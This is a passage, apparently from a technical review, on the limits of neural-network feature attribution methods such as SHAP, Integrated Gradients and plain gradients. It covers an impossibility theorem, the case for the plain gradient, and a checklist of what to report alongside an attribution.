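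Trained networks could still be more regular than the theorem allows for, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, for changes of up to 10% of the feature's range in either direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing, including plain gradients, at least for changes of this size to single pixels.

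The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, and it limits what a user can infer from their scores. Sarpong and Commey instead summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a short list of desirable properties. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a result closer to that summary. When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rely on different ones. A ranking that orders every pair of features and is faithful to each model must then change from one model to another, so it can't also be stable.

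Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. Suppose the output can't change by more than L per unit of a feature, and somewhere within a range of width δ it differs from its current value by ε. The output must then differ at least slightly over a width of at least ε/L, so a random test value has at least an ε/(Lδ) chance of revealing the dependence. With L = 1, δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, 22 random values reveal it at least 90% of the time. Testing joint changes to many features is much harder. In the paper's example with ten features, reaching over 90% takes about 20,000 model runs, and that number grows exponentially with the number of features.

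### The case for the plain gradient, and the reply

The best argument for the plain gradient is that it measures exactly how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. It depends only on the model's behaviour near that input, so behaviour at a distant baseline can't distort it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, it perfectly separates the features the output is sensitive to from those it isn't. An engineer worried about slight errors in a sensor reading needs this information. For A at x = 1, the gradient correctly shows that such errors hardly matter, while the Integrated Gradients score of −1 could cause needless alarm.

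How small the change must be depends on the model and can't be determined from the gradient alone. As printed, the proposition fixes one size of change for a whole class of models. This is too strong, because some model in a rich class could be flat at the input but bend within that distance. The answer is also exact only for the chosen output, and a single logit can include the arbitrary part shared by all the logits that Srinivas and Fleuret describe.

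Those who want to explain contributions reply that users often aren't asking about the effect of a small change. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) base their argument on saturation. A loan applicant may want to know which parts of an application account for the difference between its score and the score of a typical approved application. Completeness ensures that the attributions add up to this difference, and the impossibility theorem doesn't contradict that.

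However, this reply doesn't justify using an input's contribution to predict how the output would change if that input changed. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' overall survival. This inference can fail because an input can have a Shapley value of 0 and still affect the output, as both inputs of C do.

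### What to report with an attribution

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. The next table groups its items and adds a row for the size of the change. The checklist covers size only indirectly, through the baseline, the path and the choice of perturbations. The middle column is based on their example for Integrated Gradients, and the last column suggests equivalents for a plain gradient.

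| What to state | Integrated Gradients | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Model and output | ResNet-50, logit of the predicted class | The same, or a logit difference with both classes named |
| Features and display | Individual pixels | Pixels, with the rule for combining colours and any rescaling |
| Baseline | A heavily blurred copy of the image | None |
| Size of change | From the blurred copy to the image | Infinitesimal |
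| Method settings | Straight path with 200 steps, error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps | Any smoothing or changes to the backward pass |
| Dependence on the model | Passed weight randomisation | Result of the same test, with the similarity measures |
| Accuracy and stability | Insertion score of 0.74, and a limit on how much small input changes alter the map | Effect of larger steps on a sample of low-scoring pixels |
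| Known weaknesses | Inactive ReLUs and unfamiliar images on the path | Turning points, plateaus and matching inputs |

For methods that use random samples, researchers should also report the number of samples, the random seeds and the variation between runs. The checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard, and its examples could be more informative. One gives an insertion score of 0.74, which is hard to interpret without the score for a random ordering of the same pixels. The other, a credit-risk model, reports only cosine similarity for the randomisation test, although *qZACH-ViT* shows that this measure can be misleading.

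These details are also needed to interpret disagreements between methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Before concluding that two methods really disagree, they advise checking that both use the same output and features, comparing their baselines and definitions of a missing feature, and measuring each method's approximation error.
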